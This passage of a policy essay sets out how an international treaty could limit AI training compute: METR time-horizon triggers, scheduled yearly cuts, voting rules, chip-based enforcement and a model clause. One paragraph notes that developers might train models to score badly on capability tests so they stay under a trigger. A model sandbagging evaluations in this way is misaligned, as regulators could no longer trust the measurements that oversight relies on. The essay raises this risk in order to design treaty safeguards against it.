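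Measurements below 16 hours can be very uncertain too. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With a trigger at 16 hours, one government could claim that the model had passed it and another that it hadn't, both citing the same result. METR (2026) reported that correcting for uncertain task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

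METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Any fixed set of tasks will eventually become too easy for models, so a treaty should name a body to maintain the test and require it to replace tasks before that happens.

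The trigger also has to go off early. Time horizons have doubled about every four months, so they grow eightfold in a year. If the lower limit took a year to bind, a treaty meant to act before models reached 16 hours would need a trigger at two hours. But GPT-5 had reached about three hours by August 2025, so that trigger would have been passed before the treaty was signed. Models trained under a cap would probably improve more slowly, which would allow a somewhat higher trigger, though nobody knows how much higher. The treaty could avoid the year's delay by making the lower limit take effect as soon as the evaluators publish the result.

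Developers could manipulate the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar tasks. Under a treaty, companies would want low scores instead, and might train models to do badly on the test.

Governments could also argue for a more convenient test. METR (2026) reports that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. That may well be true, but a model that struggles with ordinary office work could still help someone make a weapon.

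A state could block the trigger by keeping its models away from the evaluators. The treaty can deal with this by treating an untested model as if it had set off the trigger. Withdrawal is a harder problem, because the state whose model sets off the trigger probably has the most to gain from leaving the treaty at that moment.

### Scheduling the cuts in advance

The parties could instead agree at the start that the limit will fall by a fixed factor each year unless they vote to stop it, much like the Montreal Protocol's original 50% cut in CFCs. The schedule can be useful even if the estimate of $g$ is imperfect. This table shows how the limit compares with the right level after three years.

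| True value of $g$ | Limit never changes | Limit falls threefold a year | Limit falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 times too high | Right | 8 times too low |
| 6 | 216 times too high | 8 times too high | Right |
| 16 | 4,096 times too high | 152 times too high | 19 times too high |

Even if the schedule is based on an estimate that is far too low, it removes most of the error. If the estimate is too high, the limit becomes stricter than intended, which hinders ordinary research but is easier to correct later than a dangerous model. A limit that fell sixfold a year from $10^{24}$ FLOP would reach $10^{21}$ in less than four years, so the schedule also needs a floor, below which the parties would have to rely on other controls.

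A leading state would have to win a vote to block a scheduled cut. If blocking a cut required the consent of both the United States and China, either could keep the schedule going by refusing. Both are likely to demand a veto, and this rule would give them one that protects the cuts.

Developers could schedule a large run just before each yearly cut. Smaller, more frequent cuts reduce the benefit of doing so. A sixfold yearly reduction is the same as a cut of about 36% every quarter or 14% every month.

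Withdrawal remains the main weakness, because the temptation to leave would grow every year that the limit worked. Computation for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued outside the treaty and algorithms improved sixfold a year, a state that left could gain the equivalent of 30 times as much computation after one year and 27,000 times after three. These numbers overstate the practical advantage, since more computation brings diminishing returns and a departing state would need time to build data centres.

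Chips could enforce a schedule directly. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each set of rules on a chip would expire after, say, three months. Without an approved replacement, the chip would shut down or fall back on a stricter set. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to approve new rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the approving governments extend the existing rules, but a government might secretly approve an extension for its own chips after agreeing to stricter rules. Serial numbers on approvals could help prevent that.

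### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

The parties could also require fewer votes to lower a limit than to raise it. If all 90 voted, for example, 46 votes might be enough to lower it, while raising it might take 68. This would protect the number in the annex from lobbying, but a party that wants a looser limit wouldn't need 68 votes if it could keep the others from getting 46.

The rule helps most if leading states can't veto a cut. As a compromise, a majority could lower the limit with the support of either the United States or China, but raising it would require both to agree. Whichever of the two had fallen behind could then back a cut that the evidence didn't justify, to hold back its rival. A maximum yearly reduction would limit the harm. The outvoted state could still leave the agreement, and it would have a better excuse than if the cut had followed a schedule it accepted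 at ratification.

### A model clause

The clause below combines a schedule with unequal votes. Annex A contains the limits and their floors, and Annex B lists the United States and China. Negotiators would have to agree on the numbers.

> 1. On the first day of each quarter, the training limit and the monitoring limit each fall by 36%, but not below the floors in Annex A.
> 2. Each year, the expert panel publishes an estimate of how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling. From the next quarter, the cut in paragraph 1 matches that estimate, within a range of 24% to 50%. If the panel publishes no estimate, the cut stays the same.
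> 3. The parties may suspend the cuts for up to one year by a two-thirds vote that includes both states in Annex B.
> 4. A majority of the parties voting, including at least one state in Annex B, may make further cuts of up to tenfold in any year.
> 5. The parties may raise a limit only by a three-quarters vote that includes both states in Annex B, and only after the panel has reported on the risks.
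> 6. A party that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound by the limits and open to inspection for twelve months.

Quarterly cuts of 24%, 36% and 50% correspond to $g$ values of 3, 6 and 16. The range in paragraph 2 prevents a panel from stopping the cuts or making them extreme if it comes under political pressure. Paragraph 4 would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because it lets one leading state help to tighten the limit against the other's wishes. If the negotiators dropped it, the scheduled cuts would continue, but the parties would have no quick way to respond to a sudden jump in efficiency.

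### A drafter's checklist

- Write down the value of $g$ behind each limit, and who can change it.
- Add up the whole delay from new evidence to a binding limit, including a missed meeting, and calculate the drift at $g$ values of 3, 6 and 16.
- Set the first limit for the date when it will bind, not the date when the experts made their estimate.
- Check that unmonitored runs won't catch up with the ban before the first review.
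- Specify which computation counts, including further training and heavy use after training.
- For every decision, state what happens if the parties disagree, the panel doesn't report or a developer refuses a test.
- Count how many states can block a cut, and how many can block an increase.
- Decide what happens to models that developers trained legally under an earlier, higher limit.
- Make the notice period for withdrawal at least as long as the slowest leading state would need to restart large training runs.
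- Name the level below which inspectors can no longer enforce a compute limit, and require the parties to agree on other controls before the schedule reaches it.
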